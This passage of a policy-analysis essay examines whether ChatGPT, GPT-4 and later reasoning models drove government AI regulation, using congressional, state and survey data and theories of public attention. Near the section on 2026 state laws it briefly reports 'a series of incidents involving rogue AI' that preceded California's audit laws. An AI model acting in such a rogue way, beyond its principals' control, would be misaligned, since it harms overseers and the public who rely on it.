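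Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences during the year, but they still think it reasonable to expect "substantial jumps in support for AI regulation as AI advances". This assumes that support depends on capability. The survey doesn't justify that assumption, because capability, access and publicity all rose between the two waves, and any of them could have produced the result.

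### ChatGPT or GPT-4?

The same difficulty applies to Italy's order, the Senate hearing and everything later, because they all followed both ChatGPT and GPT-4. The evidence that can help is what officials did before GPT-4's release on 14 March and what they said about each model afterwards.

Officials began to react before GPT-4 was released. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January, and by the end of March a number of schools and universities around the world had blocked it over fears of plagiarism, the Associated Press (2023) reported. Also in January, Congressman Ted Lieu introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT, calling on Congress to support comprehensive rules for AI. In early February the Garante ordered Replika, a companion chatbot far less capable than GPT-4, to stop processing Italians' data. Benifei and Tudorache's reported proposal also came in February.

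Most of these responses took little effort or commitment. A school can block a website in an afternoon, Lieu's resolution was non-binding, and the Parliament never adopted the proposal to list ChatGPT as high-risk. When GPT-4 came out, Tech Monitor still found regulators "largely silent" about generative AI. This silence is not strong evidence that ChatGPT had not influenced them, since a government that decided to act in January might not have announced anything by March.

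After 14 March, several important documents named GPT-4. The pause letter set it as the limit that developers should not exceed. The White House commitments applied mainly to models more powerful than those already on sale, which included GPT-4. At the May hearing, Blumenthal predicted that people would one day "view ChatGPT and GPT-4 like we do the first cell phone". Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, mentioned software that could turn a napkin sketch of a website into working code. OpenAI had demonstrated that ability with GPT-4, while the original ChatGPT could not accept pictures.

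ChatGPT alone explains Italy's response very well. The Garante acted 16 days after GPT-4's release, but its complaints concerned a popular product's handling of data and children, and its earlier order against Replika shows that it did not need a powerful model to act. One complaint was that ChatGPT got facts about people wrong, which a more capable model would do less often. ChatGPT alone also explains Hawley's remark about public consciousness and much of the new interest in Congress. It explains Britain's response less well, because ministers had kept to their light approach through more than three months of ChatGPT's popularity. It also does not explain why so many later measures singled out the most capable models.

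Under the EU's final deal, for example, the strictest duties would start at a set level of training computation. Press reports cited by Wolff and colleagues put the training of GPT-3.5 at around 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of that level. If that is right, those duties would not have covered the model ChatGPT launched with. One of the same reports described the new rules as guardrails for models "like GPT-4".

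The view that GPT-4 alone caused the response is harder to defend. GPT-4 cannot explain anything that happened before it came out. GPT-3.5 was also a larger gain than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, but legislators paid it little attention until ChatGPT launched. Perhaps GPT-4 was good enough to worry people and GPT-3.5 was not. That would mean capability matters only above some threshold, and a single case can't show where the threshold lies.

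The remaining possibility is that the two releases together persuaded people that AI was improving fast, which one impressive product might not have done. The second product was much better than the first and came out only 15 weeks later. Hawley spoke of "how rapidly this technology" was changing, and Durbin said the government would have to "scramble to keep up with the pace of innovation". As the horizon figures showed, this impression was due in large part to when OpenAI released its products, so officials may have been responding partly to the release schedule.

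The trouble with this explanation is that it fits almost any document written after 14 March. Britain gives it some independent support, because policy there changed after GPT-4 and the experts' warnings, not after ChatGPT alone. Studies of the summit also describe a difference between what prompted it and what it was about. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* begins with the controversy over ChatGPT's launch and counts the summit and the G7's talks on AI, known as the Hiroshima process, among the first international initiatives specifically for generative AI. EUI's *Frontier AI, power and the public interest* describes the officials behind the same initiatives as emphasising "frontier AI", the most capable models of the day.

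On balance, the two releases together explain what governments did in 2023 better than either does alone, but they seem to have had different effects. ChatGPT made politicians pay attention, and would probably have led to Italy's order and some of the hearings even if GPT-4 had come a year later. GPT-4, and the experts it alarmed, probably led governments to aim later measures at the most capable models. This suggests that public attention better predicted whether governments would act in 2023, while capability, as experts described it to them, better predicted what they would try to regulate.

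## Was 2023 the biggest surge on every measure?

It was not. Congress's interest in AI rose more in 2023 than in either of the next two years, but in 2024 and 2025 American states passed far more AI laws and federal agencies issued more AI rules. Parliaments around the world passed fewer AI laws in 2023 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022.

### Rise and level

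A "surge" can mean the largest increase over the previous year or the highest yearly total. If a town gets 10 complaints about a road junction one year, 90 the next and 100 the year after, the second year has the largest increase and the third has the highest total.

The case for 2023 as the biggest surge is strongest on congressional hearings. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), part of a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, counts 18 witnesses at hearings on AI in 2022 and 131 in 2023, an increase of 113 and more than seven times as many. The report shows 2024 only as an unlabelled bar on a chart, but its totals by subject imply at most 166 witnesses that year, and matching the 2023 increase would have taken 244. In 2025 there were 102.

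For state AI laws, the same calculation puts the largest rise in 2024 instead. The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), counts 49 laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024, a rise of 82. The rise in 2023 cannot have been more than 49, because states passed only 49 AI laws that year. The 2026 edition counts 150 for 2025, which is the highest level but a rise of only 19.

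Members of Congress proposed more AI bills in 2024 than in 2023, but the increase was larger in 2023. They proposed 171 in 2023 and 221 in 2024. Stanford HAI describes the 2024 total as almost triple the 2022 number, which puts 2022 at roughly 80. The rise was about 90 in 2023 and 50 in 2024.

The table shows these series and several others for 2022 to 2025. The figures are from Stanford HAI, except those for state bills, which are from MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* gives the 2023 count as fewer than 200 bills, and *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives the later totals. A dash means the source gives no figure.

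| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Largest rise | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at congressional AI hearings | 18 | 131 | – | 102 | 2023 | probably 2023 |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | about 80 | 171 | 221 | – | 2023 | 2024 |
| Legislative sessions that mentioned AI, 75 countries and territories | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – | unclear | 2024 |
| AI bills introduced in US states | – | under 200 | 634 | 1,208 | 2024 or 2025 | 2025 |
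| State AI laws | – | 49 | 131 | 150 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Federal AI regulations | – | 25 | 59 | 58 | 2024 | 2024 |
| National AI laws, 114 countries | over 40 | 30 | 40 | – | not 2023 | 2022 |

The first four rows measure attention and the last three measure binding output. 2023 leads on none of the output measures and clearly leads on only two of the attention measures, both for Congress. State legislators introduced at least three times as many AI bills in 2024 as in 2023, and nearly doubled that number in 2025.

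Congress's attention also lasted. It heard 113 more witnesses in 2023 than in 2022, and in 2025 the number was still 84 above the 2022 level. This fits poorly with a response function in which each famous release brings a burst of attention that fades within months. But more testimony doesn't necessarily mean more appetite for regulation, because a company may come to a hearing to argue against new rules. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017 and 2018 to 37% in the one that began in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

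### The count for 2026

States have kept passing AI laws in 2026, though it is unclear whether they will beat the 2025 total. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July. By the same count, states had passed 121 by that date in 2025 and 159 by the end of the year. California's governor signed several more in September, including one that requires a human review before an employer dismisses someone on an AI system's recommendation.

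Babwah Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have discouraged some states, since 29 had passed an AI law by July, compared with 39 a year earlier. The calendar explains part of the difference. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, as Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) point out in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*. Comparing the state totals in Stanford HAI's two editions shows that those four passed 31 AI laws in 2025. Without them, the July figure for 2025 would be about 90, so the states that met in both years were probably ahead of their earlier pace. (This subtracts one organisation's count from another's, so it is only a rough check.)

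The legislative calendar also affects the 2025 figures. Without the same 31 laws, Stanford HAI's total for 2025 falls to 119, below the 131 of 2024. The 2025 record would then be due more to four legislatures meeting again than to growing concern across the country. But MultiState's count, which rises from 99 laws in 2024 to 144 in 2025, would still rise to about 113 without the four states.

### What the counts leave out

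Three broad counts of state AI laws in 2025 are similar, at 144, 150 and 159, but most of those laws impose few requirements on AI companies. MultiState found that 28 of its 144 contained mandates for the private sector, mostly for particular industries or uses. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank, counted 26 that directly regulated AI companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, and found that 20 had passed. These smaller numbers are a better starting point for forecasting constraints on developers.

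Stanford HAI's state count includes any law whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". One example is a 2024 Massachusetts act, a $1.26 billion spending package for government technology with $25 million for AI. Counts can also understate large national laws. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) warns that the AI Index counts each law once, even if it contains several AI provisions, and gives a sweeping law no more weight than a narrow one.

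The totals include laws and orders that remove rules. The 58 federal regulations of 2025 include President Trump's order replacing Biden's and another directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Among state laws, Montana's 2025 law protects a right to own and use computing resources, and Colorado's 2026 law scales back the broad AI act the state passed two years earlier. Federal agencies may have produced almost the same number of documents in 2024 and 2025, but they were not equally cautious in both years.

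Stanford HAI also changed its method for counting national laws between editions. The 2025 edition searched the legislation of 114 countries and counted 27 AI laws in the United States since 2016. The 2026 edition covers only the G20, a group of large economies, and uses another organisation's data. It counts 25 US laws, despite covering an extra year. Its total of 11 laws across the G20 in 2025 therefore isn't comparable with the 40 for 2024, and the difference isn't evidence of a collapse. The US state figures are safer to compare, because the totals for individual states grew by 151 between the editions, almost exactly the 150 laws reported for 2025.

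### Were the later laws a delayed effect of 2023?

A law takes longer than a hearing because it needs a sponsor, a text, a legislature in session, a majority in each chamber, and a governor's signature. Most states work in two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years. Texas normally meets only in those years, so a legislator there who became worried about AI in the summer of 2023 had to wait until January 2025 for the next regular session. Texas passed five AI laws from 2016 to 2024 and 12 in 2025 alone.

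Failed bills make the delay longer. According to MultiState's *Weekly Updates*, Connecticut's legislature rejected or abandoned broad AI bills in two successive sessions before their main sponsor returned with a narrower one in 2026. The EU also had a delay. The European Parliament voted on foundation models in June 2023, but the EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025. Counting binding rules by the date they take effect would put a decision that politicians had largely made in 2023 under 2025.

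The many new models released in 2024 and 2025 did not necessarily cause the many laws passed in those years. The largest rise in state laws came in 2024, one year after the largest rise in congressional attention, which is roughly what we would expect if laws lag attention. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, after most legislatures had finished for the year, so reasoning models can explain very little of that rise.

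The delay explains the later years less well. If legislators were only responding to the concerns of 2023, the number of new bills should have started to fall by 2025. Instead it nearly doubled that year, and Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026, chatbots, kids, and* (2026) reports more than 1,500 bills in 2026. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites figures showing that bills aimed at the private sector rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025. Some of this growth must come from legislators reintroducing old bills or copying other states, but this alone is unlikely to produce a sevenfold increase in two years.

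### What the laws are about

The subjects of the laws help separate the two explanations. If legislators were responding to better reasoning models and agents, we would expect many laws to address what those systems newly made possible, such as expert scientific help or long unsupervised tasks, but few do.

Deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video of real people, were the subject of 67 of the 144 state laws that MultiState counted in 2025. Five states passed laws on political deepfakes between 2019 and 2023, and at least a dozen more did so during the 2024 election campaigns. Better image and voice generators, elections and publicity about victims are more likely causes of deepfake laws than ChatGPT or reasoning models. The laws are not clearly a response to ChatGPT, which produced only text when it launched, and they are poor evidence of a response to reasoning models,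 because better mathematical reasoning does not make fake photographs more convincing. Senator Blumenthal's cloned voice at the May 2023 hearing suggests that deepfakes were part of that year's alarm, so some delayed effect on these laws is plausible.

By 2026 the most active subject was companion chatbots, which are built to form emotional relationships with their users. Babwah Brennen found that state legislators introduced more than 100 bills on them and had passed 14 by July. Most require a warning that the chatbot is not human, and safeguards around self-harm and sexual content involving minors. MultiState connects the laws to widely reported cases of self-harm and suicide after conversations with chatbots. Republican and Democratic states passed them in similar numbers, but the parties disagreed about age checks.

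These chatbot laws are hard to explain as a delayed reaction to 2023, because the incidents that prompted them drew most of their attention later. Legislators seem to have been responding to reported harm from a product that millions of people used, rather than to capability as benchmarks measure it. A chatbot can harm a lonely teenager without being able to write good software. Capability could still matter indirectly, because people may well become attached more easily to more fluent models.

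The laws on the most capable models are the main exception. California and New York passed the first of these in 2025, requiring developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois added yearly outside audits in 2026. But legislators had started earlier. California's governor vetoed a stronger safety bill on 29 September 2024, only 17 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, so its sponsors had written it with older models in mind. Babwah Brennen and colleagues think the federal attempt to stop states from enforcing AI laws also helped push several Democratic states, including New York, into passing strong ones.

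There is better evidence of a response to newer systems in the autumn of 2026, when California passed two laws on independent checks of the most advanced models. MultiState says these laws followed an AI researcher's resignation and a series of incidents involving rogue AI. Illinois legislators had approved their audits in May, before MultiState began reporting on those incidents, so the incidents may have sped up a policy that was already spreading. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York among the most active states on AI safeguards. Most of the country passes AI laws every year without regulating the most capable models.

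## Why did ChatGPT command attention that abler models did not?

ChatGPT gave millions of people a new ability, for tasks whose results they could easily judge. Later models improved most at hard mathematics, long programming jobs and other work that few people do, and the improvements came in small steps, often only for paying customers. This probably explains most of the difference in public attention. It explains less of the difference in lawmaking, because politicians can also act on what experts tell them about models they have never used.

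### From a release to the political agenda

Public interest in a new model usually reaches government in several steps. People need access to the model, a reason to try it and a result that surprises them. Journalists then report the surprise, and experts and executives explain what it means. By then, constituents are asking politicians about AI, and politicians have a reason to hold a hearing. An expert can skip most of these steps by talking to a minister directly, as Hassabis did in Britain, but a release that depends on public interest has to go through the early steps first.

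Rauchfleisch and colleagues point out that public debates about AI are usually abstract and remote from daily life, but people could form opinions about ChatGPT by using it themselves. Users also posted its best and worst answers online, so people who hadn't tried it could still see what it did.

OpenAI's image generator DALL·E was new, striking and open to the public before ChatGPT, but it caused much less discussion. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest three reasons. Far more jobs involve writing than making pictures, AI text is harder for people to tell from human work than AI images are, and OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft gave ChatGPT extra publicity and legitimacy. The first reason is the most convincing. The third can explain only the later attention, because Microsoft did not add a chatbot to Bing until February 2023, and ChatGPT already had an estimated 100 million users in January.

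If the first reason is right, novelty and public access were not enough, and the new ability also had to matter to a lot of people. Tweets about ChatGPT support this. People whose work relied on programming or mathematics tended to join the discussion early and speak well of the product, while people who wrote for a living joined later and were more sceptical. The discussion became more critical mainly because sceptics joined it, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds. Attention was spreading to people who had more to lose, which a forecaster who saw only the average sentiment might mistake for disillusion.

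### What happened to news coverage and opinion

For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites for the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, slightly more than sixfold (the figure in the paper's abstract is tenfold). At most of the sites, between half and three quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT, so a good part of the new coverage was about AI more generally. Some sites had barely covered AI before the launch. For example, only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection came from that period.

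The articles came from Google searches made after the period had ended, and Google may favour recent pages. This could exaggerate the rise, but is unlikely to explain a sixfold increase.

The coverage also presented AI as a danger more often. Two people separately classified 200 sentences about danger from each half of the year. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Sentences about very broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled.

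But the amount of coverage changed much more than its tone. The share of articles containing any language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, while the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 377. The increase in frightening stories about AI in 2023 came mostly from the growth in coverage, since there would still have been about 317 a month if the share had not changed.

GPT-4 and the pause letter both came out in the second half of the period, so the study cannot separate their effects from ChatGPT's. The timing of Google searches helps a little, since Ryazanov and colleagues found that interest surged immediately after ChatGPT's launch. They put the rise at several orders of magnitude, which is hard to support from their chart because Google Trends gives only relative interest, on a scale from 0 to 100, and nobody was searching for ChatGPT before it existed. The chart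 is better evidence of when interest rose than of how much.

Someone also has to tell the public what a new technology means, and in Sweden academics did more of this than politicians. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians wrote 14 (or 12, as the study's figures are inconsistent). None of the politicians' pieces dealt mainly with long-term or existential risk. The number of pieces grew quickly from January 2023, and those about near-term risks, such as bias and unreliable systems, increased the most.

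Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite was steering the debate. This may go too far, because opinion pages show only whom editors chose to print, politicians have other places to speak, and the most important decisions about AI law were being made in Brussels. Still, the study suggests that most of the people who interpreted ChatGPT for the Swedish public were not the ones who would have to legislate.

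Public opinion of AI also shifted. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys about seven kinds of decision that an AI system might make or assist with. The surveys covered 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, with both samples chosen to represent Switzerland's adult population. Acceptance fell significantly for four of the seven kinds of decision. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share preferring that humans decide alone rose from 18% to 26%.

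The second survey took place eight months after ChatGPT's launch, so the unease had outlasted the initial excitement. Respondents were also judging AI more broadly, since the definition they read before answering included voice assistants and self-driving cars among its examples, and the questions were about decisions in general. ChatGPT seems to have changed how people felt about a whole class of technology, much of which had existed for years.

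As with the survey of American local officials, different people answered the Swiss survey each time, and GPT-4 came out in between. The Swiss survey also doesn't show whether acceptance kept falling once reasoning models arrived. Baumann and colleagues have longer series for the press and parliament. The share of Swiss news that mentioned AI tripled in the series to 2025, and members of the Swiss parliament raised AI much more often in the series to 2024.

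### Why later gains were hard to see

Suppose two people use each new model as it comes out. One gives it tasks that would take a person a minute, such as writing a polite reply to an email, and the other gives it tasks that would take an hour. The formula behind METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of what each would notice. The table uses METR's original horizons and sets β, the steepness of the curve, to 1.

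| Model | Chance of success on a one-minute task | Chance of success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 8% |
| o1 | 98% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 70% |

The first person sees a huge improvement with GPT-4, a modest one with o1 and almost none with GPT-5. The second hardly notices GPT-4 but sees large gains from both later models. METR's tasks are mostly programming, so these figures are not real success rates for emails, and a different β would change them. But the pattern would hold for any ability that follows such a curve, and people would stop seeing improvement once a model did their usual tasks well.

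Most people are closer to the first user than to the second. They ask for recipes, letters and explanations.

Answers also became harder to judge. Anyone can tell whether a birthday poem is funny or spot a wrong answer about their home town, but it takes training to see that a proof is correct or that one piece of software is better built than another. A lay user who gives two models a difficult mathematics problem may get a page of confident-sounding algebra from each and have no idea which is right.

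Frequent releases hid gains even from people who could judge them, because each new model was usually only slightly better than the last. Someone who had used GPT-4 in 2023 and then nothing until o3 would have noticed a big difference, but a regular user saw the same progress in small steps.

Many people could not try the abler models because they did not pay for a subscription. Someone who gave up on the free ChatGPT in early 2023 after catching it inventing facts had little reason to think the technology had changed.

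With later releases, the sequence therefore broke down at its early steps of access, personal experience and surprise. Experts could still see the gains, as ARC Prize did with o3 in December 2024. But if they wanted the public to worry about that result, they had to explain a test of grid puzzles, whereas in 2023 they could have told people to try ChatGPT for free online.

### What theories of attention predict

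Researchers had explanations for uneven attention long before chatbots, but these lead to different predictions about how much attention a more capable second model would get.

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, described policymaking as three mostly separate streams: problems, proposed solutions, and politics, which includes the public mood and who is in office. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that major change needs all three to meet during a "window of opportunity", when people are paying close attention, a workable solution exists, and policymakers have the motive and the chance to adopt it. Most windows close before anyone uses them. According to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a window can close because the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, or no single proposal wins support.

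This fits the contrast between Europe and the United States in 2023. The EU already had a draft law to which the Parliament could add duties for foundation models, while Congress had no agreed text and mostly held hearings. By 2024 the problem might have looked fixed, because the EU had passed its Act, the White House had issued its order and the companies had made promises. If so, the opportunity for new policy would have passed by the time a more capable model arrived.

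But under Kingdon's theory, a later event could also attract less attention than ChatGPT did and still produce more law. Attention tends to fade before anyone can write a solution from scratch, so advocates do better if they have one ready. By 2025, legislators had two years' worth of drafts and failed bills to work from.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, argues that Kingdon's original idea of a focusing event was too broad (Birkland, 2018). He limits the term to events that are sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a sign of worse harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time. ChatGPT's launch fits this definition only partly. It was sudden and rare, and officials and the public learned of it together, but it did not harm a particular place or group.

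On this definition, a second model should get little response just for being better, since new models are no longer rare, while a clear injury should get much more. The state laws on companion chatbots, which followed reports of suicide and self-harm, are good evidence for this view.

The economist Anthony Downs described a cycle of public attention in 1972. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists its five stages: a problem exists but few people notice it, the public discovers it with alarm and enthusiasm, people realise what solving it would cost, interest gradually declines, and the issue enters a "post-problem" stage. In Downs's cycle, a better model released while people are losing interest gets less attention than a worse one released during the alarm.

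*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* also found that governments created and reorganised agencies most often during the peak of public concern or just after it. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch, which is consistent with that finding. Congress and the state legislatures were still very active on AI in 2025, which fits less well. Public interest may have declined while institutions kept working on AI, but in that case a cycle of public interest isn't enough to forecast what governments do.

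In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people react to what an accident seems to reveal about the future as well as to the damage it does. A train crash may kill many people and cause little wider alarm, because people understand trains. A much smaller accident at a nuclear reactor can alarm a whole country, because it suggests that the experts don't understand the technology and that worse may follow. Slovic called this the accident's signal value. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues developed a framework to explain why risks that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern and large economic effects.

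If ChatGPT affected people the way an accident in an unfamiliar system does, they drew most of their conclusions from the first chatbot and few new ones from better chatbots. An AI system that did a new kind of thing could still alarm them, even if the gain in capability was modest. The comparison is loose, since most people who tried ChatGPT enjoyed it, but it would explain why the vaguest fears grew so much in the press and why American local officials wanted more regulation without becoming clearly more afraid of any particular harm.

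Over longer periods, Baumgartner and Jones find that policy alternates between "peaceful incrementalism and jarring change", which they call punctuated equilibrium. Governments can attend to only a few issues at once, so they neglect most developments for years and then overreact to one. More capable models could therefore accumulate with little response until some event causes another burst of policy, perhaps a much larger one than the event justifies. This is plausible but would be hard to disprove with AI, because the theory does not predict when the next burst will come. The record is also short, since Baumgartner and Jones typically study about 50 years of policy on an issue and ChatGPT is four years old.

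These theories can all explain a weak response to a second, better chatbot, so the weak response is little help in choosing between them. They differ on what would bring attention back: visible harm in Birkland's account, an unfamiliar kind of danger in Slovic's, and a political opening with a proposal ready in Kingdon's. Measured capability matters in these accounts only indirectly, if it produces one of those things, which a large enough gain presumably would at some point.

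### Does public attention move governments?

Public attention may have little to do with policy. Officials have traditionally relied on experts for technology policy, and they might have acted in 2023 because of what those experts said.

American policy before ChatGPT gives this objection some support. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examined 63 federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. By then the press had reported on biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes. Only 10 of the documents mentioned any scandal, disaster or protest as a reason to act, while 40 mentioned more traditional events, such as technical advances, adoption by industry or military competition. So headlines about harm had little visible effect on them. The documents hardly mentioned warnings from famous figures such as Stephen Hawking either, so this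 isn't evidence that officials were listening to alarmed experts instead. Many of the documents came from executive agencies, which may be less inclined than legislators to discuss scandals.

A second study, Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), tested the link between public and official attention more directly. It used about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff counted each weekly and used statistical models designed for series that drift over time, because two unrelated trends can look connected if both are rising.

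In a week when public messages rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more messages than the average of 6.7, an increase of 22.4% that is very unlikely to be due to chance. More attention in the New York Times went with a 13.1% increase in messages from Congress. A similar rise in Congress's messages went with only 2.4% more from the public. Another model, which let each group affect the others over the following two weeks, gave similar results, with public attention accounting for about 9 or 10% of the variation in Congress's attention.

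More public attention therefore tended to go with more attention from Congress, at least on AI. This is somewhat surprising, because an earlier study of 100 policy topics, which Schiff cites, found that the general public does not lead Congress's priorities. The difference may be partly due to who was counted as the public. People who put #AI on their messages before 2020 were unusually interested in the subject, and many probably worked in technology, so their influence on Congress is weak evidence of what happens when tens of millions of ordinary people discover a chatbot.

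Schiff also warns that the results do not prove causation. The public and Congress may both have been reacting to the same outside event, and most of the variation in Congress's messages was unrelated to the public's. Posting on Twitter also takes very little effort. Members of Congress can post about AI every week for years without passing a law, so the study supports a link from public attention to official attention, but not from official attention to binding policy.

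The subject of the attention also mattered. When the public discussed AI and the economy, Congress's messages on that subject rose by 20.2%. The estimated increase was 13.1% for AI ethics, which could easily have been chance, and close to zero for competition with other countries. Congress sent fewer than three messages a week about ethics, so a moderate effect there would have been hard to detect. But the economic result is a problem for any response function in which public attention leads directly to caution, because in those years more public interest in AI mostly went with more talk in Congress about its benefits.

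## Why did reasoning models and agents pass with little reaction before 2026?

Governments noticed the reasoning models but made hardly any rules because of them. Government testers examined several, a witness told the US Senate about o1 within a week of its release, and experts advising California's governor cited o1 and o3. Meanwhile, the federal government spent much of 2025 removing rules on AI. President Trump's return to office explains the removals well, but it doesn't explain why o1 prompted no new rules when it came out under President Biden in the autumn of 2024.

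### What officials said about each model

On 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview, Sam Altman was at the White House with executives from other AI companies. They discussed cooperation between government and industry, the workforce, and the industry's need for permits, according to the press secretary's summary in The Washington Times (2024).

Five days later, Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee questioned people who had worked inside AI companies. In his *Written Testimony*, William Saunders (2024) said that OpenAI's new system had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming competition to winning a gold medal. He also called it the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. But o1 probably did not prompt the hearing, since the Washington Times reported Saunders's planned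 appearance only a day after the launch. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) shows that neither Blumenthal nor Hawley named o1 in his opening remarks. Blumenthal spoke about election interference, sexual deepfakes and voice-cloning scams, and warned that AI as smart as people might be one to three years away.

The American and British AI safety institutes tested the full version of o1 before its release that December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 performed largely on par with earlier models, except on security problems involving cryptography. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. It solved 36% of the British institute's apprentice-level challenges, compared with 46% for the best earlier model.

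These results may understate the gain, because the version tested had trouble using tools and the earlier models it was compared with included o1-preview. But officials who relied on their own testers had little reason to think anything dramatic had happened, even though o1 scored much higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, early enough for 96 experts to assess it in the International AI Safety Report, a research review that governments had requested at Bletchley. The report imposed no duties on anyone. TechRepublic's *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* described it as an aid to government decisions and said it would be presented at the Paris summit in February.

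A search found no official statements about Operator, the agent OpenAI launched in January 2025, from the three months after its launch, though officials may have discussed it in private. Government specialists did examine its successor, ChatGPT agent, under voluntary arrangements with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), American experts found security flaws in it, which the company fixed within a business day. British experts tested the safeguards of both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 against biological misuse.

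The clearest official response to the new models came from California in June 2025, two months after OpenAI released o3. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) said that models had improved rapidly since Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, the previous September. It cited o1, o3 and the Chinese model R1 as evidence of better reasoning, and Operator as evidence of better agents. It also reported that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and that evidence of risks from biological and nuclear weapons had grown even since the report's March draft.

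This is good evidence that capability influenced official advice, but weaker evidence that it caused the advice, because Newsom had already asked for the report in September 2024. The report's recommendations led to SB 53, the disclosure law for large developers that Newsom signed in September 2025. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". California thus adopted a weaker law than the one Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, even though it now had more evidence of danger.

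### Federal policy moved the other way

The table lists each release with what governments did about AI in roughly the next three months. The policy events come mainly from Stanford HAI's timeline, and most had no direct connection to the model in the same row.

| Release | Government action on AI in the months that followed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| o3 announced, December 2024 | Trump revokes Order 14110; the US and Britain decline to sign the Paris declaration |
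| Operator, January 2025 | Trump orders agencies to remove barriers to American AI; the EU's first bans on certain uses of AI take effect |
| o3 released, April 2025 | The US drops a rule on exports of AI chips and models; the Senate rejects a ten-year ban on state AI regulation |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan; EU duties for general-purpose models begin |
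| GPT-5, August 2025 | California enacts SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots |

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including its reporting rule for very large models, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, on the day OpenAI launched Operator, he signed a new order that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy.

At the Paris summit on 11 February, 60 countries endorsed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain's refusal is weaker evidence that AI policy was loosening, because its government complained that the declaration did too little about national security.

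The Action Plan of 23 July covered innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, and came with orders on data centres, exports and government purchasing. By then, the American AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain's had become the AI Security Institute. Both continued to test models under their new names.

Capability rose more than twice as fast during these months, on Epoch AI's index, as it had before reasoning models. Yet Washington removed AI rules in 2025, when it should have been adding them if governments became more cautious in proportion to capability.

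The loosening had exceptions. The EU's duties took effect on schedule, and American states passed more AI laws in 2025 than in any earlier year. The federal government also tightened some rules. In May, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones.

### Why o1 did not fit the existing rules

Most rules for advanced models covered only those trained with more than a set amount of compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A high threshold would spare small companies, because training above it is expensive. Legislators also assumed that the models trained with the most compute would be the most capable.

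o1 weakened that assumption, because its answers improved when it spent more time on them. A developer could therefore raise a model's ability by paying for more computation each time it answered a question, which researchers call inference compute. None of that computation counts towards a training threshold.

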